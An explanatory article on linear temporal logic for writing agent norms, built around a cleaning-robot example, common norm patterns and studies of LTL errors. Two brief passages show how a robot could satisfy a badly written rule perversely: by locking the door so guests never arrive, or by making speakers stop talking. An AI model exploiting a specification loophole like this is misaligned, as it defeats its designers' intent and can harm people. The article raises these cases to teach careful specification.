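# Linear temporal logic as a language for writing norms

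## What does it mean to write a norm in temporal logic?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a sequence of states unfolds over time. It extends propositional logic with a few operators about the future, mainly "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". Computer scientists took it up in the late 1970s to state what a running program ought to do, and that is still its main use. Researchers who work on robots and other artificial agents have since used it to write norms, which are rules about what an agent must, must not or may do, such as "never damage the furniture" or "answer every request". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a piece of software or a person.

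Suppose a cleaning robot has been given the rule "clean up every mess", and at noon it is standing next to a mess. Nobody can tell yet whether it has broken the rule. It complies if it starts vacuuming a minute later, but not if it stands there forever. The facts at noon are the same in both cases, so a statement about noon alone cannot distinguish them. Compliance depends on the order of events, which ordinary propositional logic cannot express because it deals with one situation at a time.

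### A robot with four states

A state is a description of the whole situation at one step. It can hold a great deal. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot whose situation includes its battery level, the damage it has taken, the whereabouts of a human who wanders between rooms, and the dirtiness of each mess. A much smaller robot is enough to explain the logic. It has four states:

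| State | Situation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | The robot sits in its dock and the floor is clean | {docked} |
| s1 | There is a mess and the robot is not working on it | {mess} |
| s2 | There is a mess and the robot is vacuuming | {mess, vacuuming} |
| s3 | The floor is clean and the robot stands idle outside its dock | { } |

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false in each state. This robot has three: "docked", "mess" and "vacuuming". The labelling function, L, labels each state with the set of atomic propositions that are true in it, so L(s2) = {mess, vacuuming}. It is written L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states, AP is the set of atomic propositions and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. Any proposition missing from a state's label is false in that state, so L(s3) = ∅ means that all three are false in s3. Two states that differ only in battery level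 get the same label unless the designer adds a proposition about the battery.

Four connectives build larger statements out of the atomic ones. "Not p" (¬p) is true when p is false. "p and q" (p ∧ q) is true when both are true, and "p or q" (p ∨ q) when at least one is. "If p then q" (p → q) is false only when p is true and q is false. So "if vacuuming then mess" is true in all four states, in s2 because there is a mess and in the other three because the robot is not vacuuming.

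A path is an infinite sequence of states that the system can pass through. The path used throughout as the example is s0 followed by s1, s2, s3 repeated for ever: the robot leaves its dock, finds a mess, vacuums it up, stands idle, finds another mess, and so on. Replace each state by its label and the result is the trace of the path:

{docked}, {mess}, {mess, vacuuming}, { }, {mess}, {mess, vacuuming}, { }, …

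Whether an LTL formula is true of a path depends on the trace and on nothing else.

No condition on single moments can express the rule. Compare the example path with one on which the robot cleans up the first mess and ignores the second: s0, s1, s2, s3, s1, s1, s1, and so on for ever. Both paths pass through the same four states, so if a condition on one state must hold at every step, or at some step, either both paths satisfy it or neither does. If "not mess" must hold at every step, both paths fail, the example path unfairly. If "if mess then vacuuming" must hold at every step, both fail again, because there is always a moment in s1 before the robot starts vacuuming. If "vacuuming" must hold at some step, both pass.

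LTL gets round this with operators that refer to later steps. X p means that p holds at the next step, F p that p holds eventually, G p that p holds always from now on, and p U q that p holds until q does (and that q does come). The rule can then be written

G(mess → F ¬mess)

which reads: always, if there is a mess, then eventually there is no mess. The example path satisfies it, since each mess is gone two steps after it appears. The path on which the robot ignores the second mess does not, since no clean step ever follows.

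### Actions and policies

An action is something the agent can do in a state. For example, the action "vacuum" takes the robot from s1 to s2. Actions often have uncertain outcomes, which are usually modelled with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a starting state, and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A labelled MDP also has a set of atomic propositions and a labelling function. MDPs normally include a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to the agent's steps. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave it out because they use formulas to specify what the robot should achieve.

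The small robot might have the following transitions. From the dock, "undock" leads to s1 if somebody has made a mess in the meantime and to s3 otherwise. In s1 the robot can vacuum, which leads to s2, or wait, which leaves it in s1. In s2, "vacuum" clears the mess with probability 0.8 and leads to s3; with probability 0.2 the mess remains and the robot stays in s2. In s3 the robot can return to its dock or wait, and a new mess may appear while it waits.

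A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action from the current state or from the history so far. "Vacuum if there is a mess, otherwise wait" needs only the current state (with "undock" to get started). "Vacuum every second mess" needs the history, because s1 is the same state whether the robot cleaned up or skipped the last mess. The policy and chance together determine which paths can occur. The example path is one of many possible under the first policy, but it is impossible under a policy of always waiting in s1, since the robot would never reach s2. The agent's task is to find a policy under which its path satisfies the formula, or does so with the highest achievable probability.

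### From tense logic to programs

Temporal logic began in philosophy, with the tense logic that Arthur Prior developed from the early 1950s on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), he was working on old questions about how time relates to determinism and whether God's foreknowledge leaves room for human freedom. His innovation was to treat propositions as tensed, so that "it is dark" can be true now and false in the morning. His four operators were P and H for the past ("it was the case", "it has always been the case") and F and G for the future. "It is dark, it was light, and it will be light again" becomes dark ∧ P light ∧ F light. LTL keeps F and G and drops the two past operators.

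Hans Kamp added the operators "since" and "until" in his 1968 doctoral thesis. With "until" written as U, "I will keep trying until I succeed" becomes try U succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamp also proved that, if time runs in a continuous line, these two operators can express every temporal operator definable in first-order logic. Those are the operators that can be spelled out using "for every moment", "there is a moment" and "earlier than".

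Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Until shortly before, people who proved programs correct had thought mainly about programs that finish, which are correct if they produce the right output. Pnueli was interested in systems such as operating systems, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". An operating system has no final output to check, so it is correct if it responds properly to every request for as long as it runs. This is why LTL formulas are about infinite sequences.

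Pnueli modelled such a system as a set of states, a transition relation and an initial state, and an execution as a sequence of states. He remarked that the same model covers robot-driving programs, and even biological systems, provided that they change in discrete steps. To describe their behaviour, he used a fragment of tense logic with F and G as its only temporal operators. Others had used an explicit clock variable, but he thought this too powerful a tool, one that could obscure which properties of time the proofs need. He concentrated on two kinds of property: those that hold throughout every execution, and those of the form G(p → F q), "whenever p, eventually q". The second form can express the requirement that a system eventually grant every request, or that a robot eventually clean up every mess.

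Pnueli also mentioned, but did not pursue, rules that go beyond these two kinds. For example, if user A asks for a resource before user B does, fairness may require that A get it before B is served. Kamp's "until" operator expresses this naturally as "B is not served until A is". LTL now includes "until" and "next" alongside "always", and Dov Gabbay and colleagues gave it its first explicit axioms in 1980.

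### Norms for agents

LTL came to be used for norms through research on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs or robots share an environment. Norms let designers bring some order to these systems without dictating every move. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes norms as stating how agents should ideally behave. Its example is a search-and-rescue robot that joins a hastily assembled team. The robot's skills stay the same between deployments, but the team's rules change, so designers can't build the rules in beforehand. One such rule is that a robot must tell the other searchers that a room has been surveyed before moving to another.

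The robot must report a surveyed room before it goes to the next one. LTL can express this order, since "before" is definable from until. If the robot were just given the goal of telling the others, it might send the message much too late because, as van Riemsdijk and colleagues point out, few agent programming languages allow goals with a complicated temporal structure. An extra rule, "if you have surveyed a room, report it", has a similar weakness, because the robot's existing rule for going to the next room may well fire first. The researchers chose LTL because it is a general language for describing how executions should go, and because it handles both what must be done and what must not.

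Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote four norms for their simulated vacuum cleaner: keep all rooms clean, do not get damaged, do not injure humans or let them be injured, and do not talk to humans while they are speaking. The first is G roomsClean, which is stricter than "clean up every mess". It is false of any path on which a mess ever appears, however quickly the robot cleans it up, so it is false of the example path.

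### A norm as a set of paths

The central idea is to represent a norm by the set of paths that comply with it. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) treat each path through a system M as a possible behaviour, and a norm n as marking some of these behaviours as undesired. They write Viol(M, n) for the set of paths that violate n; the remaining paths comply with it.

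For the small robot and the rule G(mess → F ¬mess), the violating paths are those that from some step on never leave s1 and s2. One of them is s0, s1, s2, s2, s2, and so on, where the robot vacuums for ever and the mess never goes away. That counts as a violation even though the robot never stops working, because the formula is about the mess and contains nothing about effort. (If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, this path has probability zero.)

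A path violates a list of norms if it violates at least one of them, so the set of paths that violate the list is the union of the sets that violate each norm. A compliance specification for the list is an LTL formula that is true of exactly those paths that violate none of its norms. It can be formed by taking, for each norm, the formula that is true when a path complies with it, and joining these formulas with "and".

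Norms can also be compared by the sets of paths that violate them. One norm is more relaxed than another if its violating set is a proper subset of the other's. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a 10 km road on which cars must stay below 15 km/h. The designer also wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes there. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so a driver who obeys the limit cannot meet this goal. Raising the limit to 20 km/h relaxes the norm and cuts the trip to 30 minutes. Applying the old limit only in heavy traffic also relaxes the norm.

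*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) starts from finite traces of recorded behaviour, divided into good and bad, and studies the problem of finding a norm that the good traces obey and the bad ones violate. These norms have a condition that brings them into force and a deadline that ends them. LTL can express when such a norm is violated, and a computer can check this on a finite trace in time proportional to the trace's length.

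Describing a norm by the set of paths that violate it leaves out the reasons for the norm and the penalties for breaking it. Two norms with the same violating paths count as equally restrictive, even if the reasons behind them differ. Dell'Anna and colleagues distinguish regimentation, which makes the violating paths impossible, from sanctions, which leave them possible but attach a penalty such as a fine. The violating set is enough to describe a regimented norm, but a norm with a sanction needs the sanction stated separately.

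The formulas also have no symbol for "ought". Instead, Kasenberg and Scheutz treat every norm on their list as obligatory. Researchers dispute whether this captures obligation. Guido Governatori argued in 2015 that LTL is unsuited to real-life norms, and Alechina, Dastani and Logan replied in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (2016) that his argument applies only to one poor way of translating them.

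## When is a formula true of an infinite sequence of states?

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole path. One evaluates it by working out the truth of the smaller formulas it is built from, down to the atomic propositions, whose truth can be read off the labels. This requires a grammar, which defines what counts as a formula, and a truth condition for each way of building a formula.

### The grammar

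Let a be any atomic proposition, and let p and q be any formulas, however long. The formulas of LTL are:

- true, and every atomic proposition a
- ¬p and p ∧ q
- X p and p U q

The other operators are abbreviations. For example, p ∨ q is short for ¬(¬p ∧ ¬q), and p → q is short for ¬p ∨ q. Since p and q can themselves contain operators, formulas can nest to any depth.

The operators ¬, X, F and G apply to the shortest formula that follows them, so brackets can change what a formula means. Without brackets, G mess → X vacuuming means (G mess) → (X vacuuming). This is trivially true of the example path, because there isn't always a mess and a conditional with a false first part is true. But G(mess → X vacuuming) is false of the same path.

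### Truth conditions

In what follows, π is a path, π[i] is the state at position i (counting from 0), and π[i..] is the suffix that starts there. The truth conditions need only suffixes. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) explains that the operators never refer to earlier states, so one can move to a later time by dropping the beginning of the sequence.

| Formula | True of π exactly when |
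|---|---|
| true | always |
| a | a ∈ L(π[0]) |
| ¬p | p is not true of π |
| p ∧ q | p and q are both true of π |
| X p | p is true of π[1..] |
| p U q | there is a j ≥ 0 such that q is true of π[j..], and p is true of π[i..] for every i with 0 ≤ i < j |

An atomic proposition is true of a path if it is true in the path's first state. So "docked" is true of the example path, even though the robot leaves its dock after one step and never returns. The proposition "mess" is false of the path because it is false in the first state. People sometimes get this wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well logic students and researchers understand LTL, partly by asking them whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. In 14 answers, all from students, the error amounted to reading an F into the formula or overlooking one, although some of these students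 may just have been unsure where the trace starts.

Whether X p is true depends on everything from the next position on, and the next label alone may not determine it. For instance, evaluating X(docked U mess) requires evaluating docked U mess on the whole suffix π[1..].

The formula p U q is true of a path if q is true at some position j and p is true at every position before j. For example, docked U mess is true of the example path with j = 1, since the robot is docked at position 0 and there is a mess at position 1. If q is true at position 0, then j = 0 and p need not be true at all, because there are no earlier positions. The condition doesn't restrict p from position j on, so p may still be true when q becomes true. From position 1, mess U vacuuming is true, although the mess is still there when the vacuuming starts. Eleven answers to the trace questions that Greenman and colleagues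 set showed the mistaken belief that p has to stop being true when q becomes true.

The second part of an "until" has to occur because the condition starts with "there is a j". Consider a robot that leaves its dock, finds a mess and waits for ever: s0, s1, s1, s1, and so on. From position 1 there is a mess at every step but the robot never vacuums, so no j satisfies the condition and mess U vacuuming is false. English is looser, since a robot told to stay put until the doorbell rings has done as it was told if the bell never rings and it stays put for ever. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to put formulas into English, half of one group of 57 students and 9 of another group of 11 showed signs of overlooking the requirement that the second part occur. So did 2 of the 29 researchers, all of whom had met LTL before.

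### Four derived operators

F p ("eventually p") is short for true U p. Since "true" holds at every position, the formula requires only that p be true at some position j ≥ 0. "Eventually" includes the present, position 0, which is why F docked is true of the example path.

G p ("always p") is short for ¬F ¬p. It is true of π when p fails at no position, that is, when p is true of π[j..] for every j ≥ 0.

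Weak until, p W q, is short for (p U q) ∨ G p. It allows q never to hold, provided that p holds forever. On the path where the robot waits in s1 forever, mess W vacuuming is true from position 1, while mess U vacuuming is false. Conversely, p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q, where F q requires that q eventually hold. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen University illustrate the difference with a protocol that tries to send a message and may lose it. On some paths the message is never delivered, so the requirement that the protocol keep trying until delivery is false with U but true with W.

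The last of the four, release, is written p R q and is short for ¬(¬p U ¬q). It means that q must hold up to and including the first step at which p does, or for ever if p never does. It differs from p W q in that the condition to be kept up comes second, and must still hold at the step where the other condition first holds. If a mess vanished just before the robot switched on its vacuum, mess W vacuuming would be true but vacuuming R mess would be false, since there would be no step with both.

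### Dualities

A duality shows what happens to an operator when "not" moves past it:

- ¬X p is equivalent to X ¬p
- ¬F p is equivalent to G ¬p
- ¬G p is equivalent to F ¬p
- ¬(p U q) is equivalent to ¬p R ¬q

When a negation moves inside X, the X stays the same, because each position has exactly one next position and p is either true or false there. When a negation moves inside F or G, F becomes G and G becomes F, much as "some" and "all" swap in ordinary logic. For example, if not every step is clean, then some step is dirty.

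For norms, these laws are mainly useful for turning a rule into a description of its violation. The negation of G(mess → X vacuuming) is F(mess ∧ X ¬vacuuming), so one position with a mess and no vacuuming at the next step is enough to show that a path breaks the rule.

The negation of G(mess → F ¬mess) is F(mess ∧ G mess), which shortens to F G mess because "always a mess" already includes a mess now. This formula is true of the paths that stay within s1 and s2 from some step on, which are the violating paths identified earlier. No single position on such a path is enough to show the violation.

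Software uses the dualities to push every "not" inwards until it is directly in front of an atomic proposition. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (Biere, Heljanko and colleagues, 2006) assumes this form in its methods for finding paths that break a specification. Weak until can replace release, since ¬(p U q) is also equivalent to ¬q W (¬p ∧ ¬q). But q now appears twice, and the copies multiply when untils are nested, so the formula can grow exponentially, according to the slides from RWTH Aachen.

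### Unfolding laws

An unfolding law splits a formula into a part about the present state and a part about the rest of the path:

- p U q is equivalent to q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q))
- p W q is equivalent to q ∨ (p ∧ X(p W q))
- F p is equivalent to p ∨ X F p
- G p is equivalent to p ∧ X G p

By the first law, docked U mess is true if there is a mess now, or if the robot is docked now and the same formula is true from the next step on. An agent can therefore follow a formula as it acts by remembering only what it still has to satisfy. The automata used in planning are based on this idea.

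The law for G follows from the law for F and the dualities. G p is ¬F ¬p. Unfolding F gives ¬(¬p ∨ X F ¬p), which is p ∧ ¬X F ¬p. Moving the ¬ past X gives p ∧ X ¬F ¬p, which is p ∧ X G p because ¬F ¬p is G p.

The laws are true, but they do not define the operators. U and W obey the same law but differ in meaning. The problem arises on loops, such as when the robot stays for ever in s1, where there is a mess. The next suffix is then identical to the present one, so the law for F reduces to "F ¬mess is true here if and only if there is no mess here or F ¬mess is true here". Since there is a mess, this means only that F ¬mess is true if and only if it is true. The law therefore allows either truth value, although F ¬mess is false because the mess never goes away.

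Biere and colleagues warn that a program that encodes only the law for F can accept F p on a one-state loop where p is never true. Encoding only the law for G is safe when a program searches for paths that satisfy G p. If p is false somewhere on the loop, the law forces G p to be false, and if p is true throughout, the law allows either value, so the program can correctly make G p true.

The laws can have more than one solution, so we also need a rule for choosing between them. F and U take the smallest solution of their laws, so a position satisfies p U q only if the law requires it to. G and W take the largest, so a position satisfies G p unless the law rules it out.

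### The robot's path, position by position

The example path has infinitely many positions but only four distinct suffixes. The path returns to s1 after s3 at position 3, and everything from position 4 on repeats what happened from position 1 on. We therefore only need to work out whether a formula is true at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, treating position 1 as the one that follows position 3. Computer scientists use the term "lasso" for a path that consists of a beginning followed by a loop.

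To evaluate p U q, start with the formula false at all four positions. Mark it true wherever q is true. Then mark every position where p is true and the next position already has a mark, and repeat until nothing changes. For F ¬mess, which is true U ¬mess:

1. There is no mess at positions 0 and 3, so mark both.
2. Position 3 follows position 2, so mark position 2.
3. Position 2 follows position 1, so mark position 1.

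F ¬mess is true at every position. For docked U mess, positions 1 and 2 get marks first because there is a mess at both. Position 0 gets a mark next because the robot is docked there and position 1 has a mark. Position 3 never gets a mark because the robot is not docked and there is no mess there.

To evaluate G p, we work the opposite way. We start with the formula marked true at all four positions, remove those where p is false, and then repeatedly remove any position whose next position has been removed. In G(mess → X vacuuming), the part in brackets is false only at position 2, where there is a mess and the robot is not vacuuming one step later. We therefore remove position 2, then position 1, and then positions 0 and 3, which both lead to position 1, so the formula is false at every position.

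The full results are:

| Formula | Position 0 (s0) | Position 1 (s1) | Position 2 (s2) | Position 3 (s3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docked | yes | no | no | no |
| mess | no | yes | yes | no |
| vacuuming | no | no | yes | no |
| F ¬mess | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| mess → F ¬mess | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **G(mess → F ¬mess)** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **docked U mess** | yes | yes | yes | no |
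| X vacuuming | no | yes | no | no |
| mess → X vacuuming | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **G(mess → X vacuuming)** | no | no | no | no |
| F mess | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **G F mess** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G ¬mess | no | no | no | no |
| **F G ¬mess** | no | no | no | no |
| **F docked** | yes | no | no | no |
| **G F docked** | no | no | no | no |

The entry under position 0 is the formula's truth value on the whole path. Each row depends only on the labels and the rows for smaller formulas, so an LTL formula can be evaluated on a lasso in linear time, as Biere and colleagues note.

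G(mess → (vacuuming ∨ X vacuuming)) expresses the norm "get to work on a mess by the next step". It is true of the example path because the robot is already vacuuming at s2, while there is still a mess. The simpler formula G(mess → X vacuuming) is false of this path, even though the robot follows the norm, because it requires the robot to vacuum at the step after s2 as well, when the floor is already clean.

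### Again and again, or for good

The order of F and G changes the meaning of a formula. G F p means that for every position i there is a position j ≥ i where p is true, so p is true at infinitely many positions. F G p means that there is a position i such that p is true at every j ≥ i, so p is false at only finitely many positions.

On the example path, the floor becomes messy and then clean again every three steps, so G F mess and G F ¬mess are both true, and F G mess and F G ¬mess are both false. F docked is true but G F docked is false, because the robot is docked only at the start. F G p always implies G F p, but the reverse does not hold, since G F mess is true on this path and F G mess is false.

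Applying the dualities twice turns ¬G F p into F G ¬p. So exactly one of G F mess and F G ¬mess is true on any path, meaning that either messes keep occurring forever or from some point on there are none.

By the same step, the negation of the cleaning rule G(mess → F ¬mess) is F G mess, so the rule is equivalent to G F ¬mess. It requires only that the floor be clean infinitely often, which is less than the English might suggest. A robot that leaves the floor dirty for 999 steps in every thousand complies.

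F G p also allows p to switch between true and false any number of times before it stays true. A path on which the robot clears up two messes and then stands on a clean floor forever satisfies F G ¬mess, even though the floor was clean and then dirty again earlier. In four answers to Greenman and colleagues' trace questions, people seemed to think that p had to stay true once it became true.

The textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) uses two requirements for a group of computers that elects one of its members as leader. There must always be at most one leader (G), and there must be at least one infinitely often (G F). Requiring exactly one leader at all times would be too strict, because the group has none at the start and may have none for a while during a handover. Replacing G with G F in that requirement would allow these gaps, but it would also allow two leaders at once, provided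 that there is exactly one again later.

### One path, every path, and probability

Everything so far concerns a single path, but a designer must consider all the paths that could occur. According to *Principles of Model Checking*, a system satisfies a formula if every path from every initial state satisfies it.

Exactly one of p and ¬p is true of a single path, but a system can satisfy neither. The small robot, with all its possible actions and outcomes, is such a system. The example path satisfies G(mess → F ¬mess), but the path on which the robot waits in s1 for ever does not, so the system does not satisfy the rule. The system does not satisfy the rule's negation either, because the example path does not. The textbook gives a smaller example with three states, in which the starting state leads either to a state where a is true for ever or to one where a is false for ever. The first path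 satisfies F a and the second satisfies ¬F a, so the system satisfies neither.

"The system does not satisfy the rule" means only that at least one path violates it. Biere and colleagues' software searches for a path that satisfies the rule's negation, trying longer and longer lengths. If a system with finitely many states has a violating path, it has one shaped like a lasso, with a finite start followed by a loop that repeats forever, so searching for lassos is enough to find a violation.

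Choosing a policy removes some of the paths. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, treat the agent's surroundings as an opponent in a game. A strategy wins only if every path it allows satisfies the formula, whatever the opponent does. Suppose the opponent decides whether the small robot's vacuum works. The policy "vacuum if there is a mess, otherwise wait" then does not win, because the vacuum may fail every time, leaving the robot in s2 for ever. No other policy wins either, because there may be a mess as soon as the robot undocks and every attempt to clear it may fail.

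If each attempt in s2 fails with probability 0.2, however, the policy satisfies the rule with probability 1, although a violating path remains possible. The probability of n failures in a row is 0.2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the robot eventually clears any given mess with probability 1. The probability that it eventually clears all the messes is also 1, even if there are infinitely many.

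The probability that a policy satisfies a formula can be anything from 0 to 1. If the robot starts in s1 and follows the vacuuming policy, X X ¬mess has probability 0.8, because the first step takes it to s2 and the second clears the mess four times out of five. The formula's negation has probability 0.2. The two probabilities always add up to 1, since each path satisfies either the formula or its negation, but not both.

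## How are everyday rules written with always, eventually and until?

Most everyday rules have one of a few shapes, and each shape has a standard formula. The table lists eight, each with one trace that complies and one that doesn't. Every proposition stays false after the steps shown.

| Kind of norm | Rule | Formula | Complies | Violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing prohibition | Never damage the furniture | G ¬damage | { }, { } | { }, {damage} |
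| Conditional duty | Keep the warning light on while vacuuming | G(vacuuming → light) | {vacuuming, light}, { } | {vacuuming, light}, {vacuuming} |
| Duty due at once | Stand still when someone calls "stop" | G(stop → X still) | {stop}, {still} | {stop}, { }, {still} |
| Duty to respond | Answer every request | G(request → F answer) | {request}, { }, {answer} | {answer}, {request} |
| Precedence | Do not leave before paying | ¬leave W pay | {pay}, {leave} | {leave}, {pay} |
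| Maintenance until an event | After a positive test, stay in quarantine until you test negative | G(positive → (quarantine W negative)) | {positive, quarantine}, {quarantine}, {negative} | {positive, quarantine}, { }, {negative} |
| Achievement before a deadline | Return a borrowed book by the due date | G(borrow → (¬due W return)) | {borrow}, {return}, {due} | {borrow}, {due}, {return} |
| Duty that outlasts its deadline | Return a borrowed book, however late | G(borrow → F return) | {borrow}, {due}, {return} | {borrow}, {due} |

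The rules about the furniture and the warning light can be checked one state at a time. A path breaks the rule if any of its states is bad, and otherwise complies.

The rule about standing still needs X because an action affects only the next state. G(stop → still) would require the robot to be standing still at the same step as the call. A moving robot would then break the rule as soon as anyone called, whatever it did next.

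"Answer every request" sets no limit on the delay. It also lets one answer serve several requests. The sequence {request}, {request}, {answer} complies, since an answer follows each request. Someone who wants a separate answer to each request has to write a different formula.

### Deadlines, met and missed

In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) sort obligations by when the agent has to fulfil them. The agent must fulfil a punctual obligation at once, a maintenance obligation at every step up to a deadline, and an achievement obligation at least once before the deadline. An agent can therefore violate a maintenance obligation repeatedly, but can violate an achievement obligation only when the deadline arrives.

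LTL counts steps and has no clock, so the library's due date enters the formula as a proposition, "due". Read literally, ¬due W return means that the due date does not come until the book is returned. Borrowers cannot delay the due date, so for them this amounts to returning the book in time. The formula allows returning it on the due date itself, but replacing "return" with "return ∧ ¬due" rules that out. Some agents, however, can influence their deadlines. If a designer writes "clean the hall before the guests arrive" as ¬guests W hallClean, a robot can comply without cleaning by locking the front door so that the guests never arrive.

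Precedence and achievement before a deadline are written with the same formula. "Do not leave before paying" and "pay before you leave" both become ¬leave W pay. The formula works as a prohibition or as a deadline depending on which of the two events the agent controls.

Once the due date has passed with the book still out, the achievement formula is false whatever the borrower does next, so it gives no reason to return the book late. The table therefore has a separate formula for returning it eventually. The two are best kept as separate norms, because someone who returns the book late then breaks only the first, while someone who never returns it breaks both. Joining them with "and" would produce a single formula that is false in either case.

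Quarantine has the same problem. A person who goes out for one day and then stays in for ten violates quarantine W negative, as does a person who never comes back. Soldà and colleagues therefore use what they call a repeater, an extra atom that stands for a duty in force. At each step until the person tests negative, the repeater creates an obligation to be in quarantine at that step and then renews itself for the next, whether or not the person obeyed. Each day out is then a separate violation, which can trigger a further duty, such as paying a fine by the end of the month.

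A separate rule can also cancel a repeater, for example when a lockdown ends. With W alone, the designer would have to put every cancelling event into the original formula, as in quarantine W (negative ∨ lockdownEnds).

### One sentence, several formulas

Here are four reasonable translations of "Do not leave before paying", tested on five traces of a restaurant customer. As before, all propositions are false after the steps shown.

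| Trace | ¬leave U pay | ¬leave W pay | F leave → (¬leave U (pay ∧ ¬leave)) | G(enter → (¬leave W pay)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {enter}, {pay}, {leave} | true | true | true | true |
| {enter}, {leave} | false | false | false | false |
| {enter} (stays for ever, never pays) | false | true | true | true |
| {enter}, {pay, leave} | true | true | false | true |
| {enter}, {pay}, {leave}, {enter}, {leave} | true | true | true | false |

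A customer who stays forever without paying violates ¬leave U pay, which requires payment, but not ¬leave W pay, which only forbids leaving before paying. The formula in the fourth column also forbids paying and leaving at the same step. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) proposed it as the standard form of precedence and offered a variant that allows the two events to coincide. The formula in the last column requires a payment on every visit. The others are satisfied by one payment before the first departure, even if the customer never pays on later visits.

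A designer choosing between U and W has to decide whether the norm is violated if the awaited event never happens. A customer who has eaten must eventually pay, which favours U. "Do not enter the museum before buying a ticket" has the same grammar, but ¬enter U ticket would oblige every passer-by to buy a ticket, so W is right. W is also safer when the event is outside the agent's control, such as a negative test result. Soldà and colleagues reject U for duties whose deadline may never arrive.

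Ambiguity of this sort is common in practice. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, examined 441 instructions for robots, nearly all taken from software that practitioners use, and found most of them ambiguous. Their simplest example is "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office", which may or may not fix the order. Suppose that the kitchen has to come first. An expert might write

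F(kitchen ∧ F office)

but this formula is also true of a robot that goes to the office, then to the kitchen, then back to the office. The researchers repair it by adding ¬office U kitchen, which keeps the robot out of the office until it has been to the kitchen. Here W would do just as well as U, because the original formula already requires a visit to the kitchen.

### Two published norms

Two of the formulas that Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote for their simulated vacuum cleaner depend on details like these. They write "don't talk to humans while they are speaking" as

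∀h. G(human(h) → (¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h)))

where r is the robot and h is any human. LTL itself has no "for all", but with a fixed list of people ∀h is just shorthand for one copy of the formula per person, joined with "and".

The robot may talk when h is silent and must keep quiet while h is talking. But if h never stops, the formula is false even if the robot never makes a sound. For anyone who remains human throughout, the part after ∀h is equivalent to

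G(talking(h) → ¬talk(r)) ∧ G F ¬talking(h)

The left half is the rule as most people would understand it, and the right half requires the human to fall silent infinitely often. Replacing U with W removes the right half and leaves an ordinary conditional prohibition, which can be written without "until".

If every speaker eventually stops with probability 1, the change doesn't affect a robot that maximises its probability of compliance, because the two versions differ only on paths with probability zero. But if some speakers might never stop, the version with U gives the robot a reason to make them stop by any means other than talking to them.

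The norm "do not injure humans (or allow them to be injured)" has a problem with brackets. Kasenberg and Scheutz print it as

∀x. G human(x) → ¬injured(x)

Under the bracketing rule given earlier, this means (G human(x)) → ¬injured(x). A human is always human, so the formula requires only that x be uninjured at step 0. A robot that lets somebody walk into a harmful mess at step 1 still complies. If G extends to the end of the line, the formula becomes G(human(x) → ¬injured(x)), which is clearly what the researchers meant. A human reader will supply these brackets, but a program will follow its built-in convention. This norm also has by far the greatest weight of the robot's four when it cannot obey them all.

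### How often people get formulas wrong

Two of the researchers behind *Little Tricky Logic* attended a talk on LTL in robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it. Greenman and colleagues then spent two years studying what people misunderstand about LTL.

In the first round, in spring 2020, 90 students on a university logic course answered questions and also wrote new ones for each other. Experts tend to overlook what beginners find hard, and the researchers hoped that the students' questions would make up for this. A program decided which questions to show more often, favouring those that produced disagreement. From the results the researchers put together a fixed set of questions for the later rounds:

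- 57 students answered 19 questions each in spring 2021, about a panel with red, green and blue lights.
- 29 researchers answered nine each that summer, drawn at random from nearly the same set.
- 11 students answered 19 each in spring 2022, about a locomotive, and explained their reasoning aloud. This helped to separate slips from genuine misunderstandings.

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them. The 2021 students got 47% wrong when translating English into LTL and 23% wrong when translating LTL into English. The figures were 28% and 15% for the researchers, and 47% and 24% for the 2022 students. This is a problem for norms because a designer who wants an agent to follow a rule has to translate it from English into LTL.

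Two of the researchers developed a scheme for sorting the mistakes and agreed closely when they applied it independently (Cohen's kappa was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows how often each kind of mistake occurred in the translations from English into LTL. The three rounds had 285, 58 and 55 answers, and one answer could contain several mistakes.

| Mistake | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
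|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" left out or wrongly added | 47 | 7 | 10 |
| Some other condition left out | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| F, G or U misused or swapped | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer fits another reasonable reading | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Condition placed at the wrong step | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| "Eventually" left out or wrongly added | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Connective or proposition misused | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| U confused with W | 2 | 0 | 0 |
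| Brackets missing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Could not be classified | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The most common mistake is leaving out "always", which can leave a rule with almost no effect. For example, if "keep the light on while vacuuming" is written as vacuuming → light, the rule applies only to the first step.

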